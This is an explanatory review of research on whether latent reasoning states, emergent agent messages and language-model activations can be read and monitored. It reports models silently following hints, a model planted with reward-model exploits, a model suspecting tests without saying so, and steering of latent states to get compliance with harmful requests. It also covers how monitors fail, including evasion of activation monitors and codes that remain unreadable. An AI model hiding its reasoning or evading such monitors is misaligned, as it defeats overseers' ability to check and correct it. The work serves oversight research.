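The readout supports that conclusion better than the geometry does, because two problems about eggs may produce similar vectors in both sets if their questions are similar, even if the model has calculated nothing yet. The linear map also has millions of adjustable weights, and the only baseline was leaving the states unmapped. A control with shuffled pairs, like those in the previous section, would show how much of its success came from the map itself.

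### Answers that survive without the states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also made the models answer before they had finished their latent reasoning. All the models needed at least some of their latent states for maths, but they almost never needed any for two sets of logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model gets invented facts, such as "every bompus is a wumpus", and must work out which category Tom belongs to. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps to reach a stable answer.

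Researchers had used such puzzles to argue that Coconut explores many paths at once in its latent states. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* also found no sign of this parallel search, and its Coconut model reached 96.6 per cent accuracy without latent states. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that models trained from scratch to reason in latent states searched in parallel, while models that had first learned to write did not.

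Even in maths, a model can depend on its latent states without gaining much from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning and after latent reasoning, so all three methods had the same training. In maths, latent reasoning beat direct answers by 5.9 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in another, and did slightly worse in the other two. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. The original CODI paper reported a gain of 24.7 points over direct answers, but it compared separately trained models. Much of that gain probably came from training on written solutions.

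Three other groups altered the states directly:

- Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one state at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models.
- Chang and colleagues removed all the states, or replaced them with states from another problem.
- Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped Coconut's states between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

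| Experiment | Weights in the models | Task | Answers that changed with latent reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one state set to zero | 124 million to 4 billion | School maths | About 10–20% or more in several models | – |
| The same | The same | Common-sense questions | Mostly under 10% | – |
| Chang and colleagues, all states removed | 3 to 8 billion | School maths | 10.7% | – |
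| Chang and colleagues, states swapped | 3 to 8 billion | School maths | 2.5% | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues, states swapped | 7 to 8 billion | General knowledge | 7.8–23.1% | 52.8–74.9% |

Written reasoning influenced the answer far more than latent states did in both experiments that included it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, swapping the written reasoning cut one model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.3 per cent, while swapping the latent states lowered accuracy only from 71.3 to 69.9 per cent.

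The swap by Chang and colleagues changed only 2.5 per cent of answers. More should have changed if the state held a plan that the model followed. They nevertheless describe the swap as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because the latent version moved the model towards the other problem's answer more often than the written version did (48.3 against 30 per cent), though the movements were tiny.

Nudging an early state in the direction that most favoured a chosen answer had more effect, changing 24.1 per cent of answers. This shows that the state can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what the state normally does, because the nudge is a small change calculated to have the most effect, whether or not the model ever makes such a change itself.

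### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues concluded that Coconut's states are placeholders. They trained their models on one of the two collections of logic puzzles for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models hardly used their states, then tested them on general knowledge, personality questions and harmful requests. Nothing in that training encouraged the models to store useful information about such questions in the states. The experiment shows that a Coconut model can produce latent states without using them, but it doesn't rule out that a model trained on arithmetic would use them.

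The researchers also tried to steer the models into complying with harmful requests. They used a probe to find the direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then pushed hidden states towards the harmless side. Doing this to the written reasoning succeeded 50 per cent of the time in Llama 3 and 12 per cent in Qwen 2.5. Doing it to Coconut's latent states succeeded 5 per cent of the time in Llama 3 and 10 per cent in Qwen 2.5. Coconut gave the researchers only five latent states to change, compared with a whole passage of written reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

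In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained Coconut on questions with a shortcut, a passage of background text related to the right answer. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the passage favoured the right answer and close to zero when it favoured a wrong one. They blame latent reasoning because errors from following the passage rose from 20 per cent after the first round of training, which used only written steps, to almost 100 per cent after the second. But by then the model had also had twice as much training on the shortcut. Training a model for the same number of rounds with only written steps would show whether the latent states caused the increase.

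Model size probably matters too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, stronger models changed their answers less when they lost a latent state, and Chang and colleagues used even larger models. A strong model can solve more of a short problem in a single forward pass, so it needs its latent states less. A problem that is hard for GPT-2 may therefore be a poor test of latent reasoning in a model with 8 billion weights.

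The interventions can also mislead in either direction. Replacing a state with zeros may cause errors only because the model is not used to zeros, a problem Lowe and colleagues warned about with blank messages. Removing a state may change little if the same information is available elsewhere. For example, a model may put 36 in a latent state and then work it out again from the question. This is how Chang and colleagues could read written steps from states that most answers did not depend on.

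Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their arithmetic states hold the numbers a person would expect. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the vocabulary readout may fail on models with a weaker connection to human language, such as those that learn latent reasoning from the start of training. For three of their own models, the ten best-matching tokens usually covered at least 90 per cent of the readout's probability, but for CODI on Llama it took 5,000 tokens to cover as much.

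### States that skip the next step

Li and colleagues tested whether each step in latent reasoning leads to the next, as a list of readings such as 30, 40 and 70 suggests. They changed one step and measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted at a later step. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next, but in latent reasoning, influence often skipped steps, and Coconut's early states often directly affected the last one.

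The design allows this because each step can read the cached results of all earlier steps. A monitor that lists the states in order could find the right numbers and still misidentify how the model combined them.

Li and colleagues also asked whether a state can support two answers at once. They used yes-or-no questions to which a model gave different answers on different attempts, and scored each state by the probability of its less likely answer:

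score = min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))

A score of 0.5 means the two answers are tied, and a score near zero means one has won. When the model scored each answer in a fixed template, the probabilities showed that one answer had won almost from the start, but when a separate prompt was used to probe the states, both answers kept some support until the last step. Two reasonable ways of reading the same states can therefore place the model's decision at different steps.

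### Catching a model that followed a hint

A monitor may only need to detect one thing, such as whether a model took its answer from a source it shouldn't have used. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors could do this with written and latent reasoning.

They used versions of the same 1-billion-weight Llama model that answered directly, reasoned in writing, or reasoned in six latent states with CODI or SIM-CoT. The tasks were school maths and multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Each question appeared once as it was and once with a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A case counted as hint-reliant only if the hint changed the answer:

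hint-reliant = (answer with hint ≠ answer without hint) and (answer with hint = hinted answer)

The hint in the tests was always correct. If the hint in the egg problem is 31, a model that answers 31 has relied on it only if it would have given a different answer, such as 29, without it. The monitor is given only the run with the hint, so it can't detect this reliance just by checking whether the answer matches. With wrong hints it nearly always could, because the models would rarely have given the same wrong answer by themselves.

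The original latent models did not use the hints. In maths, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent when it was given the correct answer, perhaps because the extra number interfered with its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on a mixture of questions with and without hints. Accuracy with hints rose above 90 per cent, and accuracy without them hardly changed. During this training, they saved copies of the models that relied on hints to different degrees, and they tested the monitors on all of them.

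Some monitors were language models that always read the question and the answer. Depending on the model being monitored, they could also read its written reasoning, the ten best-matching tokens for each latent state, or the steps produced by SIM-CoT's decoder. The other monitors were probes on the monitored model's activations while it wrote its answer.

Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a random hint-reliant case as more suspicious than a random other case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The new questions came from collections that neither the models nor the monitors had trained on. The scores for familiar questions are calculated from the reported drops, so they may be off by 0.01.

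| Model and what the monitor sees | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers: answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answers: activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning: reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
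| CODI: vocabulary readout and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: vocabulary readout and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: decoded steps and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In maths, latent reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as written reasoning. On familiar everyday questions, the probe did better with CODI than with the model that reasoned in writing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

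### Why maths was easier to monitor

In maths, written reasoning helped reveal when models relied on hints, because they often worked out one answer and gave another. One model wrote steps ending in 16/20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60, as the hint suggested. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79 per cent of hint-reliant cases and only 4 per cent of the others. A monitor that checked only for this contradiction would score 0.76 on Xiong and colleagues' measure, which multiplies the share of hint-reliant cases it flags (0.79) by the share of other cases it doesn't flag (0.96).

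In the everyday questions, the comparable sign was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned. For example, the model wrote that people use comforters in the bedroom, then chose "living room". Such answers appeared in 26 per cent of hint-reliant cases and 7 per cent of the others, for a score of only 0.24. A model can find a plausible reason for almost any everyday choice, whereas an arithmetic problem has few routes to the right answer. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from a random question for the hint-reliant cases, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

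The vocabulary readout helped in maths for the same reason. Its tokens often included numbers from the expected calculation, which the monitor could compare with the answer. For everyday questions, CODI's most common tokens were words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally", and SIM-CoT's were mostly fragments such as "h" and "b". The monitor had nothing in these to compare with the answer, so it did no better than with the answer alone.

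SIM-CoT's decoder was trained to reconstruct a written step from each latent state, but for the everyday questions it produced almost only variations on one sentence. When asked where the United States keeps its gold, where to buy fish and where to find a snake on a mountain, the model gave the hinted answers, while the decoder kept generating sentences about people going on holiday in a house.

Ferreira and colleagues did not test why this happened, but several features of the task make it likely. The task had only about 7,600 training questions, compared with 385,000 in maths, and each question could have many different explanations. Earlier work had also found that latent states did not improve accuracy on such questions. If a state contains little about the explanation, the decoder can learn to reduce its errors by always writing the same sentence, one that resembles the typical explanation.

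In maths, the decoder produced varied equations, but some made little sense. One problem asks how many of 600 newspapers went to District B if 198 went to District A and 209 to District C. The decoded steps included "1980-198=1710" and "198+100=278", which are both wrong and irrelevant, yet the model then gave the right answer, 193. The mistakes could equally be the decoder's or the model's, so a person reading these steps might wrongly attribute them to the model.

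### What the monitors may have detected

The probe used activations recorded while the model wrote its answer, and relied mostly on the answer token itself. It did equally well on models with no intermediate reasoning, so its success does not mean that it recovered the latent reasoning. When limited to activations from the reasoning steps, it could still detect some reliance on hints. In maths, the probe beat the vocabulary readout on latent reasoning, but reading the text generally worked better on written reasoning.

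Some of the high scores could also come from monitors recognising difficult questions rather than detecting the use of a hint. Because the hint was always correct, every hint-reliant case was a question that the model would otherwise have got wrong. In the results for direct answers, a monitor that saw only the question and answer scored 0.87 in maths, which suggests that this is possible. Testing monitors on equally difficult questions, only some of which the model answered by following the hint, would distinguish between the two explanations.

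The everyday questions show that a monitor that has learned the wrong cue can do much worse on new questions. There, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and by 0.25 for SIM-CoT, which left it close to guessing. It fell by only 0.05 or 0.06 for the models without latent states. Despite its extra supervision, SIM-CoT was therefore no easier to monitor than CODI, and it was harder to monitor on these new questions.

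Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one small model and one type of hint, on maths problems that needed about three written steps on average and at most eight. They had deliberately trained the models to follow hints, whereas a developer would be looking for behaviour that nobody had trained on purpose and might have no labelled examples of it.

In 2026, Sharan Ramjee tested something closer to a hidden motive, though this behaviour was also planted. Ferreira and colleagues report that a probe on the latent states of a Coconut-style model detected the planted misaligned reasoning even when the output looked acceptable.

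None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train the latent states. Rewarding answers that escape detection could change the states in ways that mislead a probe. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to evade monitors of their activations, and leave open whether the signs they found would remain after such training.

### DiffusionGemma

A much larger model gives encouraging results, but its vectors are unusually easy to read. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion weights and uses 3.8 billion at a time, according to *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026). It generates text by diffusion, starting with a block of random tokens and revising the whole block repeatedly rather than writing one token after another. It usually makes 12 to 16 revisions, and at most 48.

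Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined whether those vectors could carry hidden reasoning. Each one is a blend of word vectors:

*s* = Σ *p*(*w*) × *e*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the model gives to word *w* at that position, and *e*(*w*) is the word's vector. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" a probability of 0.3, the resulting vector is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog".

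The researchers then cut each blend down to its eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability above 0.03. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. This is stronger evidence than a successful readout, because the model had only what the readout kept. In a sample of 800 conversations, the tokens above the threshold were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or nearby. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up post, notes that some blends reflected uncertainty about where a word should go.

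DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary model it is based on if nobody can read the vectors, but only 1.1 times if the reduced blends count as readable. Engels and colleagues also found the two models about equally easy to monitor. However, the reduced blends keep the proportions of their words. A model could in principle use the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 as a signal, and a monitor given only a list of words would miss it.

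These results don't transfer directly to Coconut, because its latent states are hidden states that don't have to be blends of words. Engels and colleagues say that their findings depend heavily on how DiffusionGemma was built and trained, and that a different design, or extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make the vectors much harder to understand. Researchers could run the same test on Coconut by replacing each latent state with a blend of its ten best-matching tokens. If accuracy in maths held up, the blend would contain what the model needs. A collapse would mean that the states contribute more than the numbers that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found.

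## Translating messages and activations into English

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, but a translation into English could also reveal something unexpected, such as a plan or a suspicion. Researchers first tried to translate the vectors that cooperating agents send each other, and later the activations of language models.

### Same message, same beliefs

Translation systems usually learn from sentences that people have already translated. An invented code has no bilingual speakers to provide such examples, and a person and a neural agent in the same situation might choose to say different things. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) therefore treated two messages as translations of each other if they led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

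The program first works out what each message implies. If *x* is a possible situation, a listener's belief after hearing *z* depends on how often the speaker sends *z* in each situation:

*p*(*x* | *z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*z* | *x*′) *p*(*x*′)

The program then uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the beliefs from two messages are, and averages the result over whatever else the listener can see:

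mismatch(*z*, *z*′) = average of Σ *p*(*x* | *z*) ln[*p*(*x* | *z*) / *p*(*x* | *z*′)]

The best translation of *z* is the human phrase with the smallest mismatch. Suppose a car is equally likely to be entering a junction or waiting at it, and its driver, an artificial agent, sends the vector *z*. The candidate translations are two things that human drivers say:

| Message | Sent when entering | Sent when waiting | Belief that the car is entering | Mismatch with *z* |
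|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector *z* | 40% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| "Crossing now" | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.04 |
| "OK" | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.19 |

"Crossing now" is a better translation of *z* than "OK", because a listener who hears "OK" learns nothing about where the car is. But when an agent would send *z*, people say "OK" 30 per cent of the time and "crossing now" about 7 per cent, so a method that looked for the most common phrase would choose "OK".

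Andreas and colleagues proved that matching beliefs also limits the loss in performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener takes the best action given its beliefs, a translation with mismatch *D* lowers the reward by at most √(2*D*) on average. This bound is 0.30 for "crossing now" and 0.62 for "OK", so it is of little use unless the match is very close.

They could have matched the listener's actions instead of its beliefs, but they show why that would be worse for understanding. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener pulls a lever marked "large" or "small", depending on the shape's size. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many". But in this game a listener who hears "few" pulls the "large" lever, which is right for the hexagon, so a translator that matched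 only actions would choose "few". A monitor that read such translations would see the agents cooperate perfectly but would be misled about what they had told each other.

The researchers tested the method on a colour game, a game with photographs of birds, and a driving game in which two drivers who cannot see each other must cross paths safely. The human messages for the driving game came from nearly 400 games between paid volunteers. In the belief test, a listener guessed which of two situations a message came from. A statistical model took the place of the human listener, and it agreed with real people's judgments 77 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the game.

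| Driving game: correct guesses about the speaker's situation | Agent speaks, human model listens | Human speaks, agent listens |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation | 50% | 50% |
| Phrase that most often goes with the message | 45% | 45% |
| Phrase that leads to the same beliefs | 57% | 61% |

When speaker and listener shared a language, agents guessed right 85 per cent of the time and the human model 77 per cent. Translation therefore recovered only a small part of what the driving messages conveyed. It helped even less with driving. When the researchers replayed a human's moves and translated their messages for an agent, the pair finished 67 per cent of games, against 64 per cent with random translations. The method worked better in the colour and bird games. With colours, the human model did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with people's own messages.

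The method needs a list of the situations a speaker could be in, which is available from the rules of a small game. It also chooses from a fixed set of human phrases, so it can't express an idea that no player put into words.

### Learning a code without a dictionary

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, removed the need to match agents' messages with human phrases used in the same situations. Their agents played a game of picking out photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers gave the translation system a large collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message.

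The researchers started with a model of English and then trained it on the invented messages as well. Next, they used back-translation, in which the model translates an English caption into the invented language and back, and learns to recover the original caption. It does the same with messages, translating them into English and back. This can work because the captions and messages describe the same kinds of scene, so their patterns should partly match.

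The researchers varied how they chose the nine wrong photographs. They scored each translation with BLEU against whichever of the photograph's five captions it matched best:

| Wrong photographs | Right photograph chosen from ten | Vocabulary in use | Entropy of messages | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 66% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Same category as the target (other giraffes) | 70.5% | 56% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
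| Picked at random | 80.2% | 68% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Same broad group (other animals) | 77.4% | 73% | 9.3 | 6.1 |

The code from the first game was the easiest to translate. Its photographs were varied but often shared content, such as a person in both a cycling scene and a tennis scene, so the agents had to mention what set the target apart. Levy and colleagues also suggest that a code is harder to translate when it uses more of its vocabulary and its messages are less predictable. The last row fits this explanation, but the first and third games differ by more than two points despite being nearly identical on both measures.

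The scores are low, but the paper's comparison figure for Chinese is lower, at 5.7, and messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The translations usually named the main object or theme of a photograph but missed finer details. Each pair of agents had settled on its own conventions, so a photograph whose message translated well from one code was no more likely to translate well from another, even when the two codes came from the same game and only the agents' starting weights differed.

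### Partners who never trained together

Private conventions cause trouble for new partners as well as translators. Two agents that have only played with each other can do very well together but fail with anyone else. Researchers call the task of working with an unfamiliar partner, without practice, zero-shot coordination.

One approach is off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains agents to rely only on what a signal reveals by itself. In a card game where players give each other hints, two experienced partners might use "this card is red" to also mean "play this card next", which a stranger would not know. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed no such agreement, so the second meaning never develops.

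This works when signals have some meaning that does not depend on agreement. A lantern hung in a belfry as a signal has no such meaning, and neither does a vector that a network develops for its own use, so an agent that did not rely on conventions would have to ignore both.

English is also a convention, but strangers share it, so it seems a good medium for a network that describes what another network is doing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that such a network can be in the same position as the experienced card players. It learns to write for one reader during training, and then a different reader has to understand its descriptions.

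### Reading a language model's activations

The oldest and simplest activation reader is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It is the vocabulary readout that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used on latent states, applied to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer as if the model had stopped there:

readout = the *k* highest-scoring tokens in *W* · norm(*h*)

Here *W* is the model's own table of token vectors and norm is its usual final rescaling. The lens gives only a list of tokens, so it might produce "rabbit" without showing whether the model plans to write the word or has just read it.

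An Activation Oracle answers questions in words about a model's activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues made one by lightly retraining a copy of the model under study on questions whose answers they knew, such as questions about a hidden instruction the original model had received. The program puts a placeholder token in the copy's prompt. After the second layer, it rescales the activation to the length of the hidden state at that token and adds it to that state. The copy then answers the question.

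Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their method, which Anthropic published in May, uses two more copies of the model:

1. The program takes an activation *h* from a middle or late layer of the original model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
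3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector *ĥ*.
4. Training makes descriptions more likely if they led to a close match between *ĥ* and *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

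The reward depends only on reconstruction, so it does not favour readable English. Both copies are therefore given a warm start, in which they train on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A KL penalty also discourages later changes in wording. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved, much as the French–English–German translators' German had kept improving while their English deteriorated.

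### What the explanations added to audits

Anthropic used these explanations to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. So the researchers suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

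In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model affect its output, supported this account.

The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, changed the related words to match, and converted both versions into vectors with the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. The successful edits are still evidence that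 the explanation had picked out something the model was using.

The explanations also suggested that the model suspected it was being tested more often than it said so in writing. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of this suspicion in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26 per cent on a standard programming benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary use. Nobody can check these rates against what the model believed. But the signs usually became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the rates as useful for comparisons, not as measures of how strongly a model suspects a test.

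The best test of whether the explanations are useful had a known answer, because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing it. An automated auditor had to discover why the model had dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the explanations, and in under 3 per cent when it had only other tools.

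That is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed most of the time. The benefit also depended on the setting. Explanations of a later layer did not mention reward models. When the auditor could search the documents containing the invented claims, searching worked well by itself and the explanations added nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that explanations often contain false details. One explanation of the couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims were more often right when they described the general theme of a text rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means. Used this way, the explanations suggest hypotheses, and a false detail wastes some of an investigator's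 time. An automated monitor that acted on a single explanation would lack these checks.

### A perfect score for an unreadable code

Denamganaï describes these explanations in terms of two signalling games. Training is a reconstruction game, in which the verbaliser sends a text and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. Oversight is a picking game, in which a monitor reads the same text and must decide which of several accounts of the model is true. The verbaliser is not trained for the second game. Training doesn't test whether its text would also fit a false account, and in use it isn't given the accounts that the monitor is comparing.

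A high score in the first game doesn't guarantee success in the second. Suppose a model is helping someone with a trademark question, and the verbaliser has described this correctly.

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.
2. Choose a rule σ that exchanges texts one for one. Every text about trademarks changes places with the matching text about copyright, and all other texts stay the same.
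3. Alter the verbaliser so that it applies σ to whatever it was going to write. Its text *z* about trademarks becomes σ(*z*), which is about copyright.
4. Alter the reconstructor so that it reverses σ before it does anything else. It now rebuilds the activation from σ⁻¹(σ(*z*)), which is *z*, so the activation and the score are exactly as before.
5. A monitor knows nothing of σ. It reads about copyright and concludes that the user asked about copyright.

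The same argument works for any reversible rule, including one that turns every description into gibberish. As with the lanterns, a readable pair and an unreadable one can get the same reconstruction score, however high.

The proof shows that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better explanations, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a code. The two might still usually go together in the pairs that developers train. Denamganaï cites an exception from an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who gave one pair a warm start on implausible descriptions. That pair reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a pair with a normal start, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the other pair.

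### Telling a true account from a near miss

To measure readability directly, Denamganaï tested the published verbalisers for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on 96 and 93 real conversations respectively. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's request, then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. For example, where the user was writing an adventure about shifting between realities, the subject in one false version was time travel. Monitors had to rank the true account above the false ones using the transcript, the activation near the end of the conversation, or the verbaliser's explanation of that activation.

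A monitor might spot the true account from its style alone. Each monitor therefore repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation, which gave a floor for its score. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The judge that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12 per cent. In an easier test, the monitors only had to tell the true account from accounts of other conversations. These are the gains for Qwen:

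| Evidence and monitor | Finds the right conversation | Finds the true account | Finds it after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language-model judge | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Explanation, language-model judge | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation, compared by the reconstructor | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, compared by the reconstructor | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation, linear probe | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

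Nearly all the monitors that used the explanation or the activation could find the right conversation, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent. They did far worse at telling the true account from a close rival. Most of these small gains disappeared when a paraphrase replaced the true account and the rivals kept their wording (last column), which suggests that those monitors were responding to the wording more than to the claims. Only the judge kept a significant gain from the explanation. With Gemma's explanations, its gain was about 25 per cent, again much less than from the transcript.

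The judge was certainly reading its evidence. When Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the explanation and the true account, the judge picked the true account almost every time.

Some of the gap comes from the design. The study kept a rival only if a judge with the transcript had already rejected it, so a monitor with the transcript was bound to do well. The explanation also described a single activation, which may not contain every detail of a conversation. The linear probe did no better with the activation itself, so the verbaliser may not have caused all of the loss. The test also required trusting specific details in a single explanation, which Anthropic had already advised against.

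The result still matters for monitoring because a harmful act and a harmless one can share a theme. For example, "the model is deleting the user's temporary files" and "the model is deleting the user's backups" differ in one claim.

Other activation readers did not close the gap. The judge gained 19 per cent with an Activation Oracle's description of Gemma's activations, and at most 7 per cent with the logit lens. The oracle was asked only to "Describe this text", but it was trained to answer more specific questions, so it might do better if a monitor asked about each account in turn. The oracle's description and the verbaliser's explanation of the same activation also largely differed. The verbaliser's explanation did not support 71 per cent of the ideas in the oracle's description, and the description did not support 84 per cent of the ideas in the explanation.

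### Were private conventions to blame?

The relabelling argument suggests that a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor could be the cause. If they had one, the reconstructor would extract information from the explanations that an outsider would miss. Denamganaï tested this by giving each model's reconstructor the other verbaliser's explanations.

For Qwen, the outsider did just as well, since Qwen's own reconstructor gained 0.3 percentage points less than Gemma's, well within the margin of error. For Gemma, its own reconstructor gained 12 points more than the outsider when the true account had its original wording, so that pair did seem to share something private. After rewording, the outsider gained more, and it is unclear why. Both pairs failed to tell true accounts from close rivals, but only one showed signs of a private code, so such codes can't be the main explanation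 for the failure.

Rewording the explanations themselves gave a similar result. When another model paraphrased Qwen's explanations, the typical reconstruction moved only 2 per cent of the way towards the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15 per cent of the way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found that paraphrasing Claude's explanations, or translating them into French, hardly affected reconstruction.

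The likelier cause is that the explanations omit or garble the details that separate a true account from a false one. Two texts that differ in a single claim may lead to almost the same reconstruction, so training does little to make that claim accurate. Denamganaï offers this as a conjecture and proposes testing it by adding a second reward for explanations that help a reader reject false accounts. This would at least train the verbaliser on a task that monitors face, which is telling true accounts from false ones.

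### A hint that the explanations left out

A monitor that has the transcript can see what the conversation was about without an explanation. Explanations would be more valuable for facts it can't establish from the transcript, such as why the model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

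Suppose Qwen answers B when given only the question. If the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and Qwen switches to D, the hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the prompt says the professor thinks the answer is B, and Qwen answers B as before, so the hint made no difference. In both transcripts, the hint names a letter and Qwen gives that letter as its answer. Distinguishing the two cases requires the run without a hint, which the monitors did not have.

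Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints in the controls often pointed to the right one. A monitor with knowledge of the subject could therefore often guess whether a hint had changed the answer without using any information about the model. To remove this confound, which resembles the one in Ferreira and colleagues' test, Denamganaï also scored the monitors on questions the model got wrong without help, so that the hint was wrong in both versions.

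A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could often distinguish the two cases. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on the Qwen questions that removed the confound, but there were only 14 of them. These scores may be slightly too high, because the study tested nine positions and chose the one where the probe worked best.

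In 465 cases for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, none of the explanations at that position mentioned the hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor that relied on them gained more than 8 per cent, and the logit lens and the Activation Oracle did no better. Qwen's explanations at the end of the hint did refer to it, whether or not the hint went on to change the answer.

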